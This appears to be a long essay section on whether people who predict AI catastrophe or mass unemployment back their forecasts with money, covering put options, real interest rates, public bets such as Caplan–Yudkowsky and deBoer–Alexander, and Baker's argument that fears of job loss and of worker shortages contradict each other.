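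The buyer also has to know what a dollar spent on puts would return without the worry about AI. People who sell puts charge for the risk of rare but ruinous losses, so buyers lose money on average. If ordinary crashes return 90 cents on the dollar, the worry about AI adds 15 cents, and the buyer gains 5 cents on average. If ordinary crashes return only 80 cents, the buyer still loses 5 cents. On these numbers, buying makes sense only if puts are overpriced by less than 15 cents on the dollar.

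| Forecast of catastrophe | Share of catastrophes that follow a crash | Payout per dollar of puts | Expected payoff that the belief adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% over 15 years | Half | $20 | 15 cents |
| 20% over 15 years | One in ten | $20 | 3 cents |
| 20% over 15 years | Half | $50 | 37 cents |
| 10% over 10 years (Hubinger's minimum) | Half | $20 | 10 cents |
| 50% over 10 years (Soares's minimum) | Half | $20 | 67 cents |
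| 50% over 10 years | One in ten | $20 | 13 cents |
| 99% over 10 years (Bloom's professor) | Half | $20 | $3.69 |

The bet in the row with a $50 payout is worse than it looks, because a put that pays 50 times its cost usually needs a deeper crash, and fewer catastrophes would come after a crash that deep.

Puts are a very good deal for the professor. Even if he thought that only one catastrophe in ten would give any warning, he would expect to gain 74 cents on each dollar he spent on them, so Cowen's challenge to him is a good one. For Hubinger, whether puts are worth buying depends on how overpriced they are and on a guess about how much warning there will be. A sensible person in his position could buy them or not, so the absence of puts from his portfolio is very weak evidence about his sincerity.

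These calculations also leave out how useful the payout would be. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back because they would badly need the money after a fire. A payout before extinction might arrive with only months left to spend it, though it would be worth much more to someone who could use it to help stop the catastrophe. Cowen suggests sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering while there is still time.

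A buyer who spends $5,000 a year on premiums for 15 years and never sees a crash loses $75,000. If the 20% forecast is right, those premiums buy roughly a one in ten chance of a single AI-related payout of $100,000.

### Betting on AI instead

Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, questioned whether worriers should expect the market to fall. Yglesias, who writes a newsletter on politics and economics, said that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia stock, and he made money by doing so. They also told him to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, which he didn't do but which would also have made him money. Some recommend buying large amounts of call options on index funds, which pay out if the market climbs steeply.

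He explains this by splitting their view into two claims, that AI will become transformative and that there is then a real chance it kills everyone. Their policy proposals rest on the second claim, but the first matters more to an investor. On this account, the opposite of the worriers' view is that AI is a bubble, and worriers and AI enthusiasts should own much the same investments. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

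He predicted that Cowen would not be satisfied, and Cowen had in fact already rejected this kind of answer. Long positions are "easy bets", he wrote in August, since someone who is totally wrong about AI can still expect a normal return from owning shares. He thinks that only short positions show what a person really believes. (He also says he is close to agreeing with the investor Victor Niederhoffer, who thought that nobody should ever be short overall.)

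The point about easy bets holds for an index fund but is much weaker for someone with most of their savings in a few AI companies, who gives up the protection of diversification. In July 2026, as Cowen reported in The Free Press, the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks. A person who keeps their shares through losses like that has risked a lot of money on the claim that AI will be transformative. Holding the shares is consistent with also fearing extinction, but an optimist would hold the same ones, so it can't show that the fear is real.

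There is also a more formal argument for staying invested. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces an analysis from the blog Model Thinking, in which an investor divides money between safe bonds, AI shares and other shares. The investor's p(doom) turns out to have no effect on the division. The textbook formula for a simpler case, with one kind of share, makes it easy to see why:

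share of wealth in stocks = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here *μ* is the expected return on shares, *r* is the return on bonds, *σ* measures how much share prices swing, and *γ* is the investor's dislike of risk. The hazard rate does not appear because extinction would wipe out the value of bonds and shares alike. Fear of extinction is therefore no reason to prefer one to the other, although it is a reason to spend more and invest less in total. But in the model, shares behave the same way until extinction, which rules out the earlier crash on which Cowen's trade depends.

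### The argument from interest rates

Share prices are a confusing guide to what investors think about AI, because hopes of a boom and fears of a disaster push them in opposite directions. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking instead at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. They argued that expecting either a boom or extinction would push real rates up.

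The reasoning follows from the saving rule in the previous section. Across a whole economy, spending has to grow about as fast as the economy does. If *g* is that growth rate, the rule rearranges to

r = ρ + h + γg

where *ρ* is ordinary impatience and *h* is the hazard rate. Since abundance and extinction are both reasons to spend early, expecting either one makes lenders scarce, and borrowers have to offer more. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, a safe economy that grows by 2% a year has a real rate of 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

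Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever gone above 5%. In an earlier version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, they calculated how much various forecasts should raise the 30-year rate, assuming that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise lifts growth to 30% a year.

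| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. Anyone who disagreed could act on that disagreement in two ways. One was to short long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. Duration measures a bond fund's sensitivity to interest rates, and a fund with a duration of 20 years loses roughly 60% of its value if rates rise by three percentage points. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano seems to have made this trade, as he has written that he was short 30-year government bonds.

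The other was to borrow. Someone who sees a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average. Unlike the puts and the bond trade, this works even if the end is sudden and no investor ever notices the danger. But the interest rate has to be low enough. Allowing 3% a year for ordinary impatience, someone with the 20% forecast should borrow for extra spending only if the loan costs less than about 4.5% a year after inflation. For someone who forecasts a 50% chance over ten years, the limit is nearly 10%. Few borrowers other than governments can get large loans on those terms without putting up a house as collateral.

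The evidence for the theory is stronger for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and his co-authors found hardly any research on how rates respond to the risk of extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of a disaster that some people survive may instead lower rates, because fear of hard times makes people save more.

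Real interest rates are also nearly useless for telling whether investors expect transformative AI to go well or badly. In the paper's model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from zero to 100% increased the predicted 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A low rate is therefore evidence against forecasts that AI will transform the world soon, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous such AI would be.

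### What bond prices have done since

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how investors react to AI news. The latest version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the simple theory, real rates should rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth or greater danger, but they fell after these releases. Yields on some long-term government bonds dropped by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks.

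To test whether this was luck, the paper picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. Within 15 trading days on either side, random dates produced a change as extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance. The falls clustered around the 17 releases at which the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier.

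Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The evidence can be read that way. In a simple model, the typical AI release either lowered investors' expectations of annual growth by 0.05 percentage points or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi draw nearly the opposite conclusion. AI news moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with AI, so they think investors do take transformative AI seriously.

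Several economists have since explained how good news about AI could lower interest rates. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes government bonds safer because it raises tax revenue far more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the fundamental value of the debt. In Maresca's 2026 model, rates also fall while growth takes off, and in the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, Maresca advises caution about inferring expectations of AI from bond yields. In an earlier Maresca model, rates rise well before transformative AI arrives, as households compete for wealth. If reasonable models can predict either rising or falling rates, the direction of rates alone is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

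Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. A theory in which rates depend only on how fast AI improves does not explain that difference.

The American ten-year real rate has risen from 1.6% when Chow and his co-authors first wrote to 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). If longer rates rose by as much, a bond fund with a duration of 20 years has lost about a quarter of its price, and people who shorted it in early 2023 have done well.

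The 1.3-point rise in real interest rates since 2022 is consistent with investors seeing a moderate chance of transformative AI. It is roughly what the paper's table gives for a 20% chance by 2043, although the table covers 30-year rates. But the same model gives a real rate of 2.8% even when there is no prospect of transformative AI, so the current level of rates does not fit any forecast of it.

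Rising interest rates also have more ordinary explanations than AI. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that most of this year's rise in ten-year rates was in real rates rather than expected inflation, but he did not attribute it to AI. When the ten-year yield went above 5% in November, EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Rises Above 5% as Oil Prices Advance* (2026) attributed the rise to inflation, oil and the prospect of further increases by the Federal Reserve. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) recorded a rise in the real rate of 0.29 percentage points between 6 and 16 November, more than twice the typical movement around the release of a new AI model. Only the shortest forecasts for transformative AI imply a rise too large to confuse with ordinary movements. If investors gave a 50% chance to transformative AI within ten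 years, and the simple theory were right, real rates would be far higher than they are.

### Reading beliefs from prices

Cowen wrote in 2024 that market prices offer "basically" no support for predictions of doom, and that people who admire prediction markets should find this embarrassing. His argument assumes that investors have considered the question. A LessWrong reader had already disputed that assumption in 2023, suggesting that a search of trading firms' internal messages would turn up almost nothing about AI timelines and interest rates, and that prices can't reflect thinking nobody has done. Others replied that traders may ignore a question because they see no way to make money from it.

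The objection was stronger then than it is now. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, says in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may push real rates down over the medium term. Professional investors are plainly thinking about AI and growth, but there is much less sign that they are thinking about extinction. They also have less reason to, because a trader who foresees extinction profits only if other people notice before it happens, while one who foresees a boom before everyone else can get rich and enjoy the money.

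Market prices also reflect the opinions of people with more money more strongly. If a small group had correctly worked out that AI was about to kill everyone, they could put all their savings into shorting government bonds and barely move the price, because that market is worth about $32 trillion. Stable bond prices are some evidence that the group is wrong, but no evidence that its members are insincere, since Christiano could be short 30-year bonds and sure of his reasons without moving the price.

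## Bets on human extinction and on mass unemployment

A bet needs only one person who disagrees, whereas a trade against the stock market pays off only if other investors change their minds in time. Both sides of a bet also have to say what they expect and by when. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks intellectuals ought to bet on what they claim. In a 2016 post at Econlib, he wrote that he used to think people who bet were fools, but he now called those who refuse "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards".

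That standard is hard for people who predict extinction to meet, because an ordinary bet on extinction is worthless to them. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end within a year, Bob disagrees, and each stakes $100. If Alice is wrong, she pays Bob, but if she is right, they are both dead and she can't collect. She should therefore refuse the bet at any odds, however sure she is.

*Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post, describes a way round this, the up-front bet, which the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. Bob pays Alice today, and she has a year to enjoy the money. If the world is still there afterwards, she pays him back with something extra.

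### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Caplan made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares now runs. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while any biological humans are "running around on the surface of the Earth". If an AI took over and left a few thousand people alive, Yudkowsky would still owe the money, so the bet covers less than most people mean by p(doom).

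Paying back double looks like a good deal for anyone who puts extinction above 50%. But Yudkowsky has the money for 13 years before he owes anything, and the true break-even point depends on what those years are worth to him:

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + d)¹³

Here *p* is the probability of extinction before 2030 and *d* is the rate at which he discounts future money, after inflation. The right-hand side is the expected repayment, discounted to 2017.

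| Real discount rate | Probability of extinction at which the pessimist breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% or more | 0% |

The probability of extinction that would justify taking the bet depends heavily on the discount rate. For someone who would otherwise hold safe bonds, 2% is a reasonable rate, and accepting the bet implies a real fear of extinction. Shares have historically returned about 5% a year after inflation, so the bet is worth taking at only a 6% chance of doom for someone who would otherwise sell shares. A person with credit card debt would gain by taking Caplan's $100 even if they were certain that humanity would survive. Willingness to take the bet therefore reflects impatience and borrowing costs as well as beliefs about AI.

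The same goes for Caplan, who could have made the bet as an investment. If the world survives and Yudkowsky pays, Caplan earns 5.5% a year after inflation, slightly more than shares have earned in the long run.

If Yudkowsky had put the $100 into an S&P 500 fund, it would now be worth more than $320 even without dividends, while his debt, adjusted for inflation so far, is roughly $280. He could therefore be wrong about AI and still make money. Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum also argued about interest when they negotiated another up-front bet. One had proposed 4.5% a year, and the other wanted more because he expected shares to return around 10%.

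Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced that a second pessimist, Greg Colbourn, had accepted the same two-for-one terms, with $250 up front and $500 due in 2030. The terms are worse for someone who accepts them later. A pessimist who accepts with seven years to go, for example, pays the equivalent of over 10% annual interest. At a 2% discount rate, the break-even probability of catastrophe rises from 35% to 43%, and the catastrophe has to happen in about half the time.

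Colbourn also made a much bigger bet of €10,000 with Vasco Grilo, a frequent writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, on whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn wanted a sum large enough for people to notice, and said he had offered to bet up to $250,000. A bet of that size is better evidence of sincerity than Yudkowsky's $100, because someone who was only pretending to expect extinction would expect to lose a painful amount of money.

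### Money that has to be paid back

An up-front payment helps a pessimist only if they spend it before the catastrophe. To be certain of repaying Caplan $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have needed to set aside $155 in 2017, assuming a real return of 2%. Caplan gave him $100, so he would have had $55 less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never bet.

The bet gives a pessimist more to spend only if they plan to repay it from future income, which makes it an unsecured loan. One forum reader who defended the bet accepted this, and thought the pessimist could find the money if the deadline approached and the world looked likely to survive. That would be easy enough with $200, but repaying $200,000 could bankrupt the pessimist, so few optimists would hand over that much without collateral.

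Up-front bets also don't solve the problem of keeping score. If AI kills everyone in 2029, Yudkowsky wins, but nobody will be left to record it. Caplan is proud of having won every public bet he has made, and he says his record impressed Yudkowsky. But no sceptic can have a recorded loss on a bet about extinction.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a bet with Caplan that avoids most of these problems. He suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether this will be good or bad. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky can win $5,000 in either case if the change comes by the end of 2044. Either man can expect to be paid if he wins, unless the bad outcome is extinction.

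### DeBoer's offer to Alexander

Bets about jobs are simpler than bets on extinction because the winner will be able to collect and the government publishes the figures. In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander $5,000 at even money that the American economy would remain "normal" until 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics as the test because he thinks vague terms such as AGI let AI enthusiasts change the criteria later.

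DeBoer listed 17 conditions and would win only if all of them held. Users of Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade with play money, soon put odds on them. The table lists nine of the conditions with their April 2026 odds from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

| Condition on 14 February 2029 | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
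| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity has not grown by over 8% in any year, or 20% in three | 78% |
| GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
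| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |

The other eight cover inflation, profits, wages, inequality and the dominance of the largest companies.

Alexander declined the three-year version. In the reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that such large economic effects might take a few more years. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036, but deBoer did not accept those terms. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarises an interview deBoer gave that month, he saw Alexander's reply as a motte-and-bailey, a tactic of making an extravagant claim and then retreating to a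 modest one under pressure.

Alexander had not made the extravagant claim that would justify the accusation. DeBoer had called him a signatory of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Alexander did help write it, but he points out that he said when it came out that he saw only about a 20% chance of things moving that fast. So he had given his slower timeline long before deBoer offered him any money. The people predicting that most office work would disappear within a year or two were mainly executives at AI companies, and deBoer had not offered them the bet.

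### Whether Alexander's own numbers favoured the bet

Alexander's June list of forecasts makes it possible to check. Besides his 25% chance of AI capable of most knowledge work by 2027, he gives a 25% chance that such AI will actually be doing half of knowledge jobs within three years of its arrival. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%

Even that is generous for an outcome by February 2029, because if AI arrived in late 2027 and took almost three years to reach half of knowledge jobs, it would get there in 2030.

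Alexander's numbers could imply a higher chance of winning than this, for two reasons. The probabilities are probably not independent, since he thinks that AI improving itself could bring both an early arrival and a quick spread. If early arrival guaranteed a quick spread, the figure would be 25%. DeBoer could also lose well before AI did half of all knowledge work, for instance if productivity jumped by 9% in one year. But an even-money bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 50%, and it is hard to reach that from Alexander's numbers without counting on something other than AI. He published the list four months after the offer, so a critic could suspect that he fitted his forecasts to his refusal, though his remark about *AI 2027* makes that less likely.

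When the list appeared, one reader skipped this calculation and mistakenly argued that anyone who sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 should accept 3:1 odds on knowledge employment collapsing by the end of that year. Another reader replied that Alexander's two forecasts together imply a 1 in 16 chance of half the jobs disappearing by 2030, for which the fair odds are 15:1.

Outsiders also thought deBoer was slightly more likely to win. The economist Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, put his chance at about 60%, and on 23 February traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put it at 61%. At 60%, accepting the bet would lose Alexander $1,000 on average. Kling is not sceptical about AI, and he expects many or all of deBoer's limits to be breached within six or eight years.

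Much of the remaining 40% comes from one badly worded condition. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to promise that no occupational category would lose half its jobs, because some small sub-category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts American workers into 22 major groups and into more than 800 detailed occupations, and traders on Manifold argued about which deBoer meant. If he meant major groups, he had little risk of losing, because the largest change the bureau projects for any of them over a decade is about 12%. The risk was much higher with detailed occupations. Even if each of 800 occupations had only a one in a thousand chance of halving in three years, the chance that at least one did would be 55%. The LessWrong user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

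The other conditions have the opposite fault. DeBoer would win even if unemployment reached 17% and GDP grew by 30% in three years. One Manifold trader refused to bet because deBoer could win after an upheaval or lose over a minor change in a small occupation, and called the terms self-contradictory.

DeBoer defended the 18% figure in a comment under Kling's post, saying that unemployment had reached about 15% during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI and that he had found it hard to choose limits that only AI would breach. That is a good reason for wide limits, but they also meant that the bet could test only the most extreme forecasts about jobs, and Alexander had not made such a forecast.

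DeBoer had as good a reason to turn down Alexander's counter-offer as Alexander had to turn down the three-year bet. Alexander proposed the same bet for 2036, but the limits deBoer had chosen for three years make little sense over ten. Productivity growth of 2.1% a year, about the current rate, adds up to 23% in a decade, so if deBoer's 20% limit applied to the whole period, he would lose in an ordinary economy. GDP would pass his 35% limit if it grew by just over 3% a year. Alexander needed fairly easy limits at even money, because in his most likely scenario AI takes over half of jobs only in the late 2030s, after the bet would have ended.

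### Other bets on jobs and growth

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, offered a simpler bet in September 2025. In *Hey, AI Job Doomers*, he bet $100 that America would have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than in September 2025. He addressed the challenge to chief executives and investors, particularly the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. The stake is about 0.0000011% of Khosla's fortune.

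Khosla had predicted that AI would be able to do 80% of any job within five years, and that by 2040 people would not need to work to survive. Neither forecast implies that there will be fewer white-collar jobs in 2027, since someone can believe both and expect office employment to keep growing until 2029. Atkinson also didn't say which jobs count as white-collar or whose figures would settle the bet, though this may not matter much with $100 at stake.

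Grilo made a bet on unemployment with David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks. Manheim had said that his median forecast for American unemployment was above 6%, and that he would bet on more than 8% at reasonable odds. Grilo offered to stake $10,000 against Manheim's $5,000, and Manheim agreed to a fifth of those amounts. If the monthly rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo pays $2,000. Otherwise Manheim pays $1,000. Manheim breaks even on average if the probability of unemployment above 8% is one in three.

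His reasoning was only partly about AI, since he was also pessimistic about American economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely. Other forum members believed he should have held out for 3:1 odds. If he wins because of an ordinary recession, the win will not support his forecast about AI.

The largest of these bets is about economic growth. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, together with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. At these odds, his side would break even on average if it had a 20% chance of winning.

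The bettors took about two days on X to agree. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. It includes only human beings in the population, even if official statistics someday include AIs. It also names the exact data series and explains what happens in a close call, but payment relies on honour, with no money in escrow. People who disagree about AI do bet substantial sums when the terms suit both sides.

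A bettor also has to consider what the winnings will be worth. MacAskill's side can win only if the economy is growing explosively, and by then many people may be so rich that an extra $40,000 hardly matters. If a dollar were worth half as much to the winners in that world, they would need a one-in-three chance of winning to break even, instead of one in five. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, though, which might still badly need the money. Winnings from a bet on unemployment would be worth more than usual, because Manheim would get his $2,000 when jobs were scarce and many people needed money. Someone who fears for their own job could sensibly accept slightly bad odds on such a bet, for the same reason people buy insurance.

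### The labour market at the end of 2026

So far the sceptics are winning. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), released on 4 December, put unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Manheim wins only if the rate averages more than twice the November figure over 2027. If the labour force stays the same size, about 24 million more people would have to be unemployed by February 2029 to break deBoer's limit.

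The unemployment rate does make the economy look a little better than it is. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by a million over the past year. The number of unemployed people fell by 900,000 in the same period, so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If AI led workers to retire early or stop looking, a forecaster could be right about the damage and still lose a bet on unemployment. DeBoer covered this possibility with his condition on people aged 25 to 54, while Grilo and Manheim did not. But the effect so far is small. If the missing million had all stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, unemployment would be around 4.5%.

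This matters more for Atkinson. With total employment flat, white-collar jobs are less certain to rise by next September than they must have seemed in 2025. He could lose the bet because of retirements or lower immigration, even if AI has eliminated no jobs.

Productivity growth is far below deBoer's limit of 8% in a year. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. When deBoer gave his interview in February, the figure for 2025 was 2.7%, almost double the average of the previous decade, and he was wary of attributing even that to AI.

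Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, sees "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reported in August. Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, likewise saw no significant effect on the American labour market as a whole in July, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson does expect an effect on entry-level jobs, and in an August paper he, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

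A 19% gap is serious for the workers affected, but it would barely affect any of these bets. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, losing 19% of them reduces its total employment by about 2%. DeBoer's conditions for white-collar workers allow falls of 35% and 45%. So an economist could expect AI to do real harm to new graduates, publish evidence of it, and still bet on deBoer's side.

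These figures favour deBoer's forecast for the next two years, but they don't count against Alexander, who never bet against it.

### What a refusal can mean

Turning down an even-money bet shows, at most, that a person puts their chance of winning below about 50%. Alexander could refuse deBoer's bet and still believe there was a 30% chance of economic upheaval by 2029, which would be an alarming forecast. Critics who treat a refusal as proof of disbelief usually assume the forecast was much more confident than it was.

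Risk aversion can raise the required probability further. A reader who replied to Caplan's post on Econlib thought "knaves" was harsh, because someone may be very confident and still hate the thought of losing. The effect depends on the size of the bet. Someone with a total wealth of $20,000 and a *γ* (the measure of caution in the saving rule) of 2 should want a 62.5% chance of winning before staking $5,000 at even money. For a $100 stake, the figure is barely above 50%. Khosla could not plausibly cite risk aversion in reply to Atkinson, though he could say that his forecast was about later years.

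Some people refuse to bet because they expect an argument about the terms. The dispute over "occupational category", which was between strangers with only play money at stake, shows that this fear is reasonable. Others doubt that someone from the internet would pay them after ten years, or wonder whether the bet is legal.

Many people also dislike gambling. One of deBoer's readers described the demand for bets as a norm borrowed from professional traders. Traders bet all day, so it is suspicious when one suddenly declines, but a refusal from someone who never bets means very little. This excuse would not have worked well for Alexander, because his interest in prediction markets was one of the reasons deBoer chose him. His better defence was that the odds were bad.

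Disbelief is the most likely explanation for refusing a bet when the other explanations don't apply. Suppose someone says there is a 90% chance of mass unemployment by 2029, bets regularly on other subjects, can easily afford to lose, and refuses a clearly worded bet at even money. It would be hard to believe that they meant the 90%. None of the people in this section who turned down a bet fits that description.

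A critic can learn more by asking what odds someone would accept. If a forecaster would take 4:1 but not 3:1, their probability is probably between 20% and 25%, or a little higher if they are cautious. Sceptics can usefully be asked the same question. DeBoer thinks that people have lost their minds about AI, yet he offered Alexander even money, which only requires him to think his chance of winning is a little more than 50%. Moll and Ho put up four dollars for every one on the other side, which requires a chance of at least 80%.

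## Warning of mass job loss and of worker shortages at once

Few people who write about AI and jobs bet on their forecasts, but many also write about birth rates, immigration or the national debt, and a critic can compare what they say on these subjects with what they say about AI. If a columnist expects AI to put most people out of work and also expects a lasting shortage of workers, the two forecasts contradict each other.

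Dean Baker, an economist who co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, has made this charge for years. An early version appears in *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth*, which he wrote after The New York Times profiled Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and feared that AI would upend the job market. Baker's *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the “Which Way Is Up?” Problem* (2024) gives the fullest version. It accuses the Times, The Atlantic and The New Yorker of warning gravely about one problem and then, an issue later, about its opposite. His favourite example is the worry that AI will eliminate all the jobs, paired with the worry that falling birth rates will leave too few workers. "If we don't have any jobs," he asks, "why would we need more workers?"

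Baker argues that mass job loss would also remove several other worries. A country with too few jobs wouldn't need immigrants to fill them, though it might want immigrants for other reasons. For far fewer people to produce as much as before, output per hour would have to grow very fast, perhaps by 5% or 6% a year. The economy would then grow faster than the national debt, Social Security (the American state pension) would have enough money, and wages could rise quickly without causing inflation. So either the predictions of mass job loss are wrong, or many other writers for the same publications are wasting their time on these worries.

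Baker thinks the predictions are wrong. In August 2026 he told Graham and Janis (2026) that he expects AI to resemble the internet, which put many people out of work without causing mass unemployment. But he insists that people who expect an AI boom accept its implications. In a column that May, Baker (2026) crudely told anyone who expects one to shut up about unsustainable debt, and called this "a matter of logic".

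Matt Stoller, who writes a newsletter about monopolies, makes a related comparison with Andrew Yang. Yang ran for president in the 2020 election, warning that automation would soon threaten a third of American jobs and proposing to pay every adult $1,000 a month. By early 2022 employers had about two vacancies for every unemployed person. The labour market had moved in the opposite direction from Yang's forecast, at least for a while, but he had not contradicted himself. The pandemic caused much of the shortage by pushing older workers into retirement and holding down immigration, so the episode is a good reason to distrust forecasts with confident dates but weak evidence about what AI will do in the 2030s.

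### What faster productivity growth would do

Baker's charge depends on productivity, which is output per hour of work. In 2024 he cited a forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, that productivity would grow about 1.6% a year. Compounded over ten years, that growth would raise output per hour by 17%. Growth of 5% a year would raise it by 63%.

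The extra growth matters a great deal for the debt. CBO (2026) projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP this year to 120% in 2036. The table gives rough estimates of the 2036 figure if people worked as many hours as CBO expects but produced more per hour. The fourth column assumes that the government collects 17.8% of the extra GDP in tax, the same share of GDP it is projected to collect in 2036, and borrows that much less. Interest rates and spending in dollars stay as projected.

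| Productivity growth per year | Rise in output per hour over ten years | Debt in 2036, counting only the larger GDP | Debt in 2036, counting extra tax as well | Wage growth that fits 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 17% | 120% of GDP | 120% of GDP | 3.6% |
| 3% | 34% | 105% | 94% | 5% |
| 5% | 63% | 86% | 63% | 7% |

Baker is right that at 5% the debt problem mostly goes away. His claim that 3% would be enough to make the debt look inconsequential is harder to accept, because debt would still be 94% of GDP, only a little below today's level.

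Forecasters have missed a boom before. In *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy*, Baker recalls that American growth averaged over 3.9% a year from 1995 to early 2001, compared with a baseline projection of 2.6%. The economy ended up about 8% larger than expected. The federal budget went into surplus in those years, and unemployment was low.

That boom was good for the budget because people kept working. The table makes the same assumption, which is a strange one to make about a forecast of mass job loss. The economy grows through productivity and through hours:

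GDP growth ≈ productivity growth + growth in hours worked

Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year for ten years, but customers buy only as much as CBO expects. Employers would then need 28% fewer hours of work, which would be a disaster for workers. The economy would be no larger than in CBO's projection, so debt would still reach 120% of GDP, even without any extra spending on unemployment benefits. A forecaster could therefore predict both mass job loss and a debt crisis without contradiction if they thought AI would mostly replace workers instead of adding to output.

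Few forecasters expect a case that extreme. If hours fell by 10%, which would already be a terrible loss of work, GDP would still be 25% above the projection and debt would be 96% of GDP, not counting any extra tax revenue. Baker is right about most of the range, but the conclusion depends on how much output grows, which can't be determined by logic alone.

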